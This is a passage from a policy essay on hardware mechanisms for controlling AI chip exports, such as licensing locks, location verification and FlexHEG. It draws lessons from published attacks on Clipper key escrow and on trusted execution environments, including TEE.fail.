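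A licensing lock conflicts with a different good practice, which is to avoid single points of failure. If a renewal fails to arrive because the licensing office has made a mistake or is under attack, an honest owner's processors may all sit idle. Escrow did not carry this risk, because a Clipper telephone would have kept working even if both key stores had been destroyed.

The complexity premise is somewhat weaker for AI chips because far fewer people are involved. Clear would have covered billions of phones, whereas advanced AI chips are mostly in data centres and one company designs most of them. A licensing office would deal with chip owners instead of thousands of police forces. It would not have to hide its work from the owners, so engineers could test the system openly.

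But the office would still have to verify who was requesting each licence. A licence names one chip, so an impostor gains little by requesting one for a stranger's chip, but a smuggler gains a lot by posing as the registered owner of a chip that has left the country. Landau's objection about frequent use also applies, because the regulator would sign more than five million licences a year if 100,000 chips ran on weekly licences. The manufacturer's key in a location scheme would be used less often, because the manufacturer can certify each chip once and the chip then signs its own replies.

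Watermarking rules can reach far more developers, since anyone can adapt an open-weight model, and in this respect they are closer to what "Keys Under Doormats" warned about in 2015. But a faulty watermark, which may label a genuine photograph as artificial, does much less damage than a faulty escrow system, which can expose people's files.

### Targets and foreign demands

Whether an AI mechanism creates a dangerous target depends a good deal on how quickly officials need to use it. Police wanted keys within two hours. Licences expire on a known date, so a regulator could sign a week's supply in one session, on a machine with no network connection and with several officials present. That would remove one of the main reasons "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) gives for considering escrow keys unsafe. It would not help with a kill switch, which must work at once, so someone has to keep the means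 of using it close at hand.

In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, so if the matching private key were stolen, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new public key. Honest owners would install it, but smugglers with forged licences would have good reason not to, and their chips would continue to accept the forgeries.

The records are also a target. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues observed that each encrypted message would have to include a pointer to whoever could recover its key, which would show attackers where to concentrate. A register of chips, owners and locations would similarly give a foreign intelligence service a list of data centres to study. For a simple location check, this is probably a more realistic danger than a stolen key.

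The jurisdiction premise changes more than the others when applied to AI. Phones cross borders with their owners, and each government wants to read the phones of its own suspects. Data-centre chips stay in place, and few places make advanced ones, so most countries are in a weak position to demand a matching mechanism. Chip controls are also harder to escape, because a phone owner could get around Clear by downloading software, while an accelerator is hardware. But an American licensing lock would give one government power over machines in other countries. Foreign governments would probably have asked for the same access under escrow, but they may respond to a lock on imported chips by asking for a veto over its use or refusing the chips.

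### When the owner is the adversary

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) warns mainly of criminals, spies and corrupt insiders who would harm the user. With chip controls, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can keep it in a private building and spend months trying to defeat the mechanism.

Escrow schemes also needed some protection against their users. Tromer pointed out that Clear relied on owners being unable to alter the unlocking software on their own phones. He thought this almost impossible to guarantee on complex consumer devices, since people usually found ways around Apple's restrictions soon after each update. A chip lock needs more of this protection, because a smuggler has much more to gain than the average phone owner.

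A smuggler could try a version of Tromer's decoy against location checks by leaving a small computer at the approved site to pass each question on to the real chip abroad. The server would detect the delay this adds. If the smuggler had extracted the chip's private key, however, the decoy could answer immediately without contacting the chip. Location verification thus relies on the same delay measurements that Tromer suggested as a repair for Clear, and in both cases they work only as long as the device's secrets have not been extracted.

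A criminal who breaks an escrow system harms its users, whereas an owner who breaks the lock on his own chip undermines export policy without making other customers' chips less safe. Evidence that owners can defeat chip locks therefore supports the critics' claim that the mechanisms will fail to catch smugglers, but not their separate claim that the mechanisms endanger honest users. To support the second claim, they need to show that an outsider could steal the licensing key, corrupt the firmware or shut down the licensing service.

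The demand in "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) for a detailed design is as reasonable for chips as it was for phones. Supporters of location checks are better placed to meet it, because Nvidia already has a working tool. Petrie's licensing design is specific enough for readers to find faults in it, such as the forged licence that would block all later ones. Even a complete design would not settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because a threat analysis cannot show how many smuggled chips a location check would find, or how often a licensing service would fail its honest customers.

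## Laboratory attacks on Clipper and the failure to standardise key recovery

Clipper underwent practical tests as well as threat analysis. Researchers outside government experimented on working chips, and by 1995 they had found several ways to use Clipper's encryption while blocking the police access built into it.

### How the chips and the escrow system worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government's civilian agencies, set the rules for Clipper and related chips in its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The standard covered calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines. Its cipher, Skipjack, came from the National Security Agency (NSA) and used 80-bit keys. DES, the usual civilian cipher of the time, used 56-bit keys, so trying every Skipjack key would have taken about 17 million times as many attempts.

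The government classified Skipjack and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips. Anyone who knew the algorithm could have built a product that used it without the escrow feature, as Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid explained in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Denning had reviewed the system for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

Each chip permanently stored a unit key, which was unique to that chip, and a family key, which it shared with every chip it could communicate with. At the start of a call, the two telephones also agreed on a session key to encrypt the conversation.

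Technicians programmed the chips in a secure facility, about 120 an hour, with officers from both escrow agents in the room. A computer generated each unit key and a random number of the same length. It then combined the two by exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. One agent received the random number and the other received the result. Neither string reveals anything about the unit key alone, but combining them the same way restores it. The officers carried the encrypted strings on floppy disks to safes that took two people to open.

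A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid law enforcement access field (LEAF) from the chip at the other end. The LEAF was a 128-bit block containing the sending chip's 32-bit identifier, the 80-bit session key encrypted with that chip's unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The sending chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. The receiving chip recalculated the checksum from the session key and other details of the call to check for tampering. It could not verify the rest of the block because it did not know the other chip's unit key.

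An authorised wiretap would have gone as follows:

1. The telephone company sends the call to a police monitoring site, where a special computer decrypts the LEAF with the family key and reads the chip's identifier.
2. The police send the identifier to both escrow agents and certify that they have legal authority for the tap. A government attorney confirms this.
3. Officers from each agent bring their half of the unit key to the site on disk, and the computer combines the halves.
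4. The computer uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call. One chip's unit key is enough for both sides of the conversation, because both telephones use the same session key.
5. When the authorised period ends, the police erase the unit key and send the agents confirmation.

When Denning and Smid described this procedure in September 1994, the agents had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

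### Blaze's attack on the checksum

Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which made the only full product based on Clipper. Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him the equipment he tested, a prototype card for encrypting email and computer files. The card contained a more advanced relative of the Clipper chip. He asked whether he could publish what he found, and to his surprise the agency agreed.

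In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) investigated what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF. He wrote software that sent the card altered LEAFs and recorded which ones it accepted. He did not open the chip or try to break the cipher. The card rejected a LEAF if he changed any single bit, and it rejected LEAFs from earlier sessions. Blaze concluded that the protection came entirely from the checksum.

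A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If someone sends the chip 128 random bits in place of a genuine LEAF, the chip decrypts them with the family key and gets more random bits, in which the checksum field will be right by chance about once in 65,536 tries. The sender can test guesses privately on his own card until one passes, then send that one with his message. The recipient's chip accepts it and decrypts the message normally, but a wiretapper who decrypts the same LEAF finds a meaningless identifier and session key.

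Each try took Blaze's card about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes 28 minutes, but that figure comes from Blaze's May 1994 draft. The search is easy to split between machines, and he estimated that 60 cards would find a match in under 45 seconds. He also built a file-storage program that used the attack. It worked like a version without it, except that encryption took an extra 30 to 50 minutes in the background.

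The attack blocked government access without weakening the encryption, so nobody could use it to read another person's messages. Blaze observed that in a sense it made users safer, since it removed the LEAF as a way in. The attack was too slow for telephone calls. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone device had no connection through which a user could test guesses, and that it timed out if a valid LEAF did not arrive quickly. The attack was therefore a much greater threat to the planned email and file products than to the voice calls for which the government had launched Clipper.

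NIST's main reply was that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a different encryption product. That is true of two conspirators who can agree on their equipment, but it is an awkward defence of a system meant to catch criminals. The argument also does not cover someone who wants to write to ordinary users of escrowed cards. Blaze's method would let that person evade escrow without the recipient's help or knowledge.

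### Whether a longer checksum would have worked

NIST also issued a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. It explains why the checksum was 16 bits long. Manufacturers at first opposed any checksum, because a device that must receive a block of data without errors is hard to use on a noisy line. They accepted one provided the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of these. The designers had allowed 25 bits for the identifier but raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could each number their own chips, which left 16 for the checksum. If they had kept the 25-bit identifier and given the other seven bits to the checksum, Blaze's search would have taken nearly four days instead of 42 minutes.

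According to the fact sheet, the designers fully understood this kind of attack from the start and thought 16 bits enough for telephones. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, which NIST made only after newspapers reported Blaze's results.

Blaze suggested several repairs. A 192-bit LEAF would have had room for a much longer checksum, but manufacturers would have had to redesign chips, protocols and applications. A less disruptive option was to leave 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF and use the space for a 32-bit checksum. Police would then have had to guess the missing bits, which he thought would take a few seconds at most with good hardware. At the speed he measured, someone with one card would have needed about five years to forge a LEAF.

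The NSA chose another remedy for the production cards, which Denning and Smid said might count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock up after too many. Blaze had warned that this would let an attacker disable someone else's card by sending it bad data. A licensing lock has a similar problem, since stricter checks against cheating also create more ways to disable an honest owner's machine.

### Frankel and Yung's attacks

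In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Yair Frankel and Moti Yung found problems that a longer checksum would not fix. They worked with the MYK-78T, the chip AT&T used in its telephone device, on a circuit board built at the laboratories of the telephone company GTE.

Frankel and Yung called their first attack "squeezing". Suppose a criminal has a call with a law-abiding Clipper user. His equipment saves her LEAF and the session key, which both telephones have. He then calls an accomplice, reuses the session key, and sends the law-abiding user's LEAF instead of his own. The accomplice's chip accepts the LEAF because its checksum matches the session key. A chip normally generates a new random starting value each time it encrypts, which would have broken the match, so Frankel and Yung ran the chip in decryption mode and used its output to scramble the message.

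Police who tap the second call find the honest user's identifier in the LEAF and have to ask for her unit key. That key unlocks the criminal's call, but it would also unlock hers. A court might take the identifier as evidence that she was involved, or a guilty person might use a borrowed LEAF to claim that his telephone was somewhere else. The FBI's own wiretap rules required officers to verify whose communications they were intercepting, and they could not do this from the LEAF.

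Frankel and Yung thought that making the session key depend on the identities of both chips could have prevented squeezing. The attack was harder when neither caller could dictate the session key, as with AT&T's device, and the criminal then needed an accomplice.

Another version, self-squeezing, lets two cooperating callers hide their conversation from the police while appearing to obey the rules. The callers agree on a session key and calculate a second key from it. Each has a chip produce a genuine LEAF for the second key, but they encrypt the conversation with the first. Before decrypting, each caller replaces the LEAF they received with one of their own that matches the first key. A wiretapper sees properly formed LEAFs from the right chips, obtains the unit key and recovers the second key, which does not decrypt the conversation. Blaze had already shown that two cooperating users could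 leave out the LEAF, but the police would have noticed. Self-squeezing works in real time, and neither a longer checksum nor a limit on faulty LEAFs stops it.

### The attempt to standardise key recovery

When the government turned from Clipper to key recovery, it urged its own agencies to buy key-recovery products, hoping to create a market for them. Nextgov's *NSA report details risks of key-recovery technology* (1998) reported that a bill in Congress would have required agencies to buy the products. The Commerce Department had an advisory committee draft a federal standard.

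In 1998 the Technical Advisory Committee wrote to the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, that its draft was "not ready to be released for public comment", according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. That November it finished its final report, *Requirements for Key Recovery Products* (1998), which carried a notice that the government had not drafted, approved or adopted it. In March 1999 officials were still preparing to publish the draft standard for comment, according to Nextgov's *Commerce group to release key-recovery draft plan* (1999). Comments were due in November 1999, two months after the Clinton administration gave up using export rules to promote key recovery, and the government never adopted the standard.

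This is reasonable evidence that key recovery was hard to specify, even for a committee whose job was to do so. It is weaker evidence that the task was impossible, because the committee did eventually produce a set of requirements, and the policy had changed by the time the public had commented on them.

*Threat and Vulnerability Model for Key Recovery (KR)* (1998), from an office of the NSA, lists possible attackers with their resources and motives, breaks a key recovery system down into its functions, and describes general ways of attacking each. It also states, as Nextgov reported, that the greatest threat could come from officials at the recovery centres and from certain law enforcement agents.

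Like any threat analysis, the model does not estimate how often the threats would occur, but it deserves some weight because the NSA had designed Clipper and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of its successor. Many of Clipper's safeguards, such as the double-locked safes and the requirement that two people be present, were meant to control insiders. Companies holding keys commercially would have had to pay for similar precautions or do without them. An office that licensed AI chips would also have to guard against its own staff, since a corrupt official could sign licences for smuggled chips.

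### How much secrecy had to do with it

Secrecy only partly explains Clipper's failure in the laboratory. Skipjack was among its most closely guarded parts, but outside cryptographers invited by the government to examine it found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, and neither Blaze nor Frankel and Yung broke it. The flaw was in the checksum, whose length the government had disclosed. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with pointing out in an internet newsgroup on 27 January 1994, two weeks before NIST published the standard, that someone might be able to guess a valid checksum. Outsiders could find this flaw without seeing the classified design, though an open process would have let them argue about the 128-bit limit before anyone made chips.

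The closed design was partly a consequence of the access requirement. The government kept Skipjack secret because publishing it would have let anyone build a compatible telephone without escrow.

Designs that outsiders could study have had problems too. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, later proposed an escrow protocol, and *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* describes serious trouble with replacing compromised keys, among other faults. Tromer's attack on Ray Ozzie's scheme is another example. These cases suggest that access systems are hard to get right even when their designs are public. They are a small and probably biased sample, though, because researchers are more likely to look for flaws in schemes they distrust, and ordinary encryption protocols also have flaws. By 1996, as the National Research Council noted, "escrowed encryption" covered many schemes quite different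 from Clipper, so a short checksum in one design is not an argument against the others.

Self-squeezing is a stronger objection to a mandate than to a voluntary scheme. Conspirators hardly needed it while Clipper was voluntary, because they could use other encryption. If the law had banned other encryption, the police could have recognised an illegal product by its missing LEAF. But a self-squeezed call would have looked lawful until they obtained the key and found that it did not decrypt the call.

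Blaze wrote in 2011 that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism, because of the risk to the key database and the cost of special hardware. His 1994 paper had identified a more general technical difficulty in protecting the interests of a wiretapper who took no active part in the call, as Clipper tried to do. Once the telephones were sold, the police could rely only on each chip to require a valid LEAF.

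A location check largely avoids this difficulty because the server takes part in the exchange. The server's random numbers also prevent the kind of reuse that Frankel and Yung achieved with a LEAF. Watermarks are more vulnerable to Blaze's method of testing guesses privately, because anyone with access to a detector can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

A licensing lock depends on the chip as much as Clipper did, because the regulator has to trust a chip in the owner's building to stop when its licence runs out. But a digital signature is far too long to guess, and the scheme's security depends on a private key rather than a secret algorithm, so Petrie could publish his whole design without helping anyone forge a licence. A smuggler who cannot steal the signing key has to attack the chip or its firmware.

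## Attack tests on tamper-resistant hardware

Neither Blaze nor Frankel and Yung opened a Clipper chip, so their experiments did not test the sealed package that protected its secrets. AI chip controls depend on similar protection, because the chip must hold a secret that its owner cannot read or continue to enforce a rule that the owner would like to remove.

### Secrets the owner must not learn

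Extracting one Clipper chip's unit key would have exposed only the calls that involved that chip. But every chip used the same Skipjack algorithm, so extracting it from one chip would have ended its secrecy for the whole system.

The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn published "Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" in 1996, while officials were rebranding escrow as key recovery. They described attacks on smartcards and other security processors used in pay television and electronic money. Attackers routinely broke smartcards, and even a processor that a government signals agency had rated very highly was vulnerable. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that relying on tamper resistance was problematic.

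In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the chip's private key as the main security issue for location checks. A licensing lock can work without a secret on the chip, so to bypass it, the chip's owner would have to alter the circuit or firmware that checks the licence.

Chipmakers have designed most existing protections to defend owners and their customers against outsiders, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that protection against physical tampering will need higher priority.

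### TEE.fail

Confidential computing, a commercial technology that several of the proposals would reuse, provides the closest thing to a test of these mechanisms. It gives a cloud customer a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the cloud company is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and uses attestation to prove to the customer what software is running there.

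In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company announced an attack on the TEEs in Intel's and AMD's recent server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a device between a processor and its memory to record the encrypted data. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and the researchers used the repetitions to work out secret keys.

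Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts, and thought a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and an owner has both. The weakness came from a trade-off between security and memory capacity. Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version had to protect up to a terabyte.

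The researchers attacked Intel machines with fully up-to-date security and extracted the key used to authenticate a machine's attestations. They could use this key to sign false reports that software was running inside a TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside the TEE on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop a related software attack.

The attack affects Nvidia's accelerators because they work alongside these processors. Intel's attestation service, for example, collects evidence from the processor and the Nvidia chip separately and combines the two. Chuang and colleagues attacked a different system, from the company Phala Network. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. The system accepted both, although their program was running without any protection.

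The stolen key belonged to the Intel processor, not the Nvidia chip. This makes little difference to a regulator who wants proof of how a company trained a model, because that proof would depend on the kind of combined report that the researchers faked. A location check, however, can rely on the accelerator's own signature. High-end accelerators also have their main memory in the same package as the chip, so an attacker has no memory slot to use. TEE.fail is therefore strong evidence against verifying AI training with today's hardware, but only indirect evidence against location checks.

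Both processor makers answered that they had not promised to prevent such attacks. AMD does not plan any mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on Wiretap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on an older generation of its processors. Intel also indicated that it could not repair the encryption in existing processors with an update.

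*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that TEE.fail confirms AMD was right to exclude physical attacks from its guarantees. Users therefore have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. This is reasonable for cloud customers, who can choose a reputable host, but it does not help a regulator, who needs protection against the host.

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of the EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The owner of many such machines could probably repeat a software attack on each one at little extra cost, whereas a physical attack needs a technician at every server.

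### How robust are AI chips likely to be?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes the security features of current and next-generation AI chips as "unlikely to be robust". The paper is about treaties, where the opponent is a state determined to cheat.

The industry's record on tamper-resistant hardware has been called mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. The iPhone's restrictions, however, have become harder to bypass. Workarounds were common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

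Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies design the chips. Leading AI chips lack a separate security module, which several interviewed experts recommended. But one expert said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they could obtain, so adding one would not be enough. Chipmakers rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and they have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security.

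Even careful design would leave some problems. The chip's owner controls the building where it operates, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also worry that a rival country might have designed or made the chips. This matters less for American export controls, because the main designer is an American company.

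Baker and colleagues allow that existing mechanisms may prove secure enough. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and they judged likely weaknesses without testing a particular AI chip. TEE.fail supports their assessment of weaknesses because it exploited a trade-off between performance and security in hardware that the vendor cannot patch.

Ansari reached a similar view in an April 2026 survey. The survey rates a mechanism as near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research, and as requiring research and development if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

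| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Location check in software | Near-term |
| Location check in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research and development |
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial products | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a hostile state | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development |
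| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

Attestation and location checks get a lower rating when they must withstand a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside the chip, and another four years to get enough of them into use.

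### FlexHEG

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposal to put stronger security around the AI chip instead of relying on the chip's own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design meant to withstand attacks even by states. James Petrie, the first author, also wrote the 2024 licensing design.

Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could examine, encrypt and sign them. Its design would be public, so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions.

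If sensors in the enclosure detected tampering, they would trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the chip's statements. Buyers or regulators could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use it as a remote kill switch, but a false alarm could still ruin an honest owner's chip.

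The guarantee processor would also need its own protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests placing it close to tamper sensors or fragile connections, which would make it harder for an attacker who got through the enclosure to reach it.

Suppose two countries agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model. The guarantee processors in a data centre would count the operations on their chips and exchange signed, encrypted records. Together they could certify that the total was below the limit without disclosing the exact figure or how the company trained the model.

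Other possible checks include the chip's approximate location and a model's score on a safety test. A guarantee processor could also encrypt a model so that only approved machines could run it. But it could not detect why someone was running a model. A program that searches for security flaws looks much the same whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Whether FlexHEG is exceptional access depends on how it is set up. A version that only certifies facts at the owner's request is not exceptional access. Petrie and colleagues also describe versions that enforce rules, which one government or a group of governments could set and update. They suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if the owner did not install it. That would be close to a licensing lock, even if the firmware only certified facts.

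Most of this does not yet exist. Developers would have to produce the open guarantee processor, perhaps from existing open security chips, and an operation counter that owners cannot manipulate. They also lack a standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips, and governments would need to supervise the factories that make the parts. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor.

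Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say the highest standard of physical security could take several years. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Early systems might combine the confidential computing features that chips already have with a custom network controller, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Their physical protection might consist mainly of locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, so they would depend more on inspectors noticing a broken seal than on the hardware resisting an attack.

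### The cost of attacking one chip or ten thousand

Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to alter or probe thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory. The protection this gives a scheme depends on the cost of each attack and on whether the chips share a secret.

Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop and then *c* for each chip, including labour and chips ruined by mistake. If every chip has its own key, attacking *N* chips costs *F* + *cN*. If all the chips share one key, the attacker has to succeed only once, so the cost is *F* + *c* for any number of chips.

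Suppose *F* is $1 million and *c* is $8,000. With separate keys, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $81 million, or $8,100 each. With a shared key, it would cost $1,008,000, or about $101 each. Attacking only ten chips with separate keys would cost $108,000 each, more than three times the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

Separate keys therefore deter small smugglers better than large ones. The large smuggler in this example adds 27% to the price of each chip, and a buyer who cannot get the chips legally might accept that. Labour may be a bigger obstacle than money. If each chip took a technician one day, 10,000 chips would occupy 40 technicians for a working year. A government could arrange that, but a small smuggling ring probably could not.

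The example is sensitive to *c*, and TEE.fail shows that estimates of *c* can be far too high. Hobbyists can carry out its physical attack for under $1,000 with reusable equipment, whereas Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack firmware and software and treats physical attacks as realistic mainly for better-funded groups. A software attack could bring *c* close to zero, and then separate keys would add almost nothing to the cost.

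Giving each chip its own key also helps only if the verifier knows which key to expect. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a single Intel machine and could use it to sign false reports for any processor, because the systems they attacked accepted any genuine Intel key. A location scheme with a register of exported chips would be harder to cheat, since someone who stole one chip's key could fake reports only for that chip.

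Secret Network, a blockchain system that used Intel's TEEs to keep contracts private, stored the same master key in the TEE of every participating computer. Chuang and colleagues attacked one computer and obtained the key for the whole network. A chip scheme that put one shared secret in every processor would have the same weakness. It would also depend on keeping that secret hidden in every chip, as Clipper did with Skipjack.

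Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design meant to make *c* as high as possible. The design aims to stop a state from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, so it can tolerate the loss of a few. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would stop an essential circuit unless it had received a valid licence. Ansari estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up under 1% of an H100's transistors. The blocks hold public keys, so an owner would have to disable them or make them accept an invalid licence, rather than copy a secret. Most circuit-editing tools cannot resolve the parts of an advanced chip.

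Ansari doubts that the blocks would be large enough once designers had added defences against voltage tampering and against attackers who measure the chip's power use. A logical flaw common to all the blocks would also undo much of the benefit of having so many. A state might corrupt the design or the factory instead of attacking finished chips. Ansari considers this the more serious danger from states, because one success would affect an entire production run.

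### Data centres under inspection

Researchers attacking a processor in a laboratory can take as long as they like, and nobody is trying to catch them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected against attacks like TEE.fail, because outsiders cannot reach them. But the guards usually work for the owner, so if the owner cheats, only outside inspectors or employees willing to report it can make up for weak hardware.

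Inspectors can detect the large-scale cheating that matters for training a leading AI model without examining every machine. If an owner has tampered with 10% of the servers in a data centre, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Ansari similarly recommends judging the hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear verification.

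The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell when a server they examine has been tampered with. TEE.fail needed only one signing operation to reveal an Intel attestation key, so an owner might remove the attack equipment long before an inspection and leave the server looking normal. Seals on the server cases, or cameras that the inspectors control, would make this harder. The laboratory attacks cannot show whether an owner could defeat thousands of machines while hiding the work from staff and inspectors, and nobody has yet tested this.

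Inspectors do not know where smuggled chips are, so a smuggler can work in conditions much like those in a laboratory, with a private room, plenty of time and complete control of the machine. The published attacks are therefore a better guide to what a smuggler could do to a chip than to what a large company could do undetected in a declared data centre.

Since TEE.fail, some operators of affected systems have begun to check where a processor is before trusting its attestation, or to accept only processors they know are in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues describe both as ways to limit the damage. For AI chips, this remedy is partly circular, because a remote location check itself relies on a key inside the chip. Operators can avoid the circularity by having someone they trust vouch for the building, but a government cannot do this for a chip that has disappeared.

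## Trials of chip location verification and the law that would require it

On 1 October 2026 American officials arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia processors still reach China through South-East Asia, among other routes. Supporters of location checks want to expose such diversion, which requires knowing only roughly where a chip is.

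### How a server measures a chip's distance

Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals are unreliable inside data centres and easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites researchers who faked them for about $200. It recommends timing a chip's replies to landmark servers, which are ordinary servers at known locations. A single check works like this:

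1. The landmark server creates a random number, records the time and sends the number to the machine that contains the chip.
2. The machine's main processor passes the number to the AI chip, which signs it with its private key.
3. The main processor sends the signed reply back. The server records the time again and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

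The server does the timing, so the owner gains nothing by altering the chip's clock.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has travelled at most 200*t* km, so the chip is at most 100*t* km away. A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 km of the server. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, a server in Singapore could not receive a reply in less than 45 milliseconds.

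Real replies take longer than this minimum. Internet traffic seldom travels in a straight line, and IAPS gives the example of a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. Congestion and the time the chip needs to sign add more delay. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. A later, unsigned design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row and using the shortest. Several landmarks can then narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

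IAPS tested the idea on recorded connection times between cities, with a hypothetical landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a Tokyo chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka, took 24.24 milliseconds. That puts a Shanghai chip within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Japan and much of China.

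A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled, because an honest owner may have a poor connection. In the IAPS data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The unsigned design would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

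### Slowing the reply and speeding it up

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply by sending it on a detour, which can mislead a regulator trying to work out exactly where the chip is. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Adding delay does not help the owner meet a fixed deadline, because a chip that replies late is not cleared.

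Owners can also reduce the delay by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. But the signal cannot travel faster than light does in glass. Even through a straight private cable, it would take about 6.8 milliseconds to travel one way from Shanghai to Osaka, so a Shanghai chip would miss a 5-millisecond deadline that the Tokyo chip could meet.

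It is harder to detect that a chip has been moved a short distance. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, and a signal could travel between them in half a millisecond. IAPS estimates that leasing a fibre between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. To rule out chips in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a response deadline so short that chips actually in Gdańsk might miss it.

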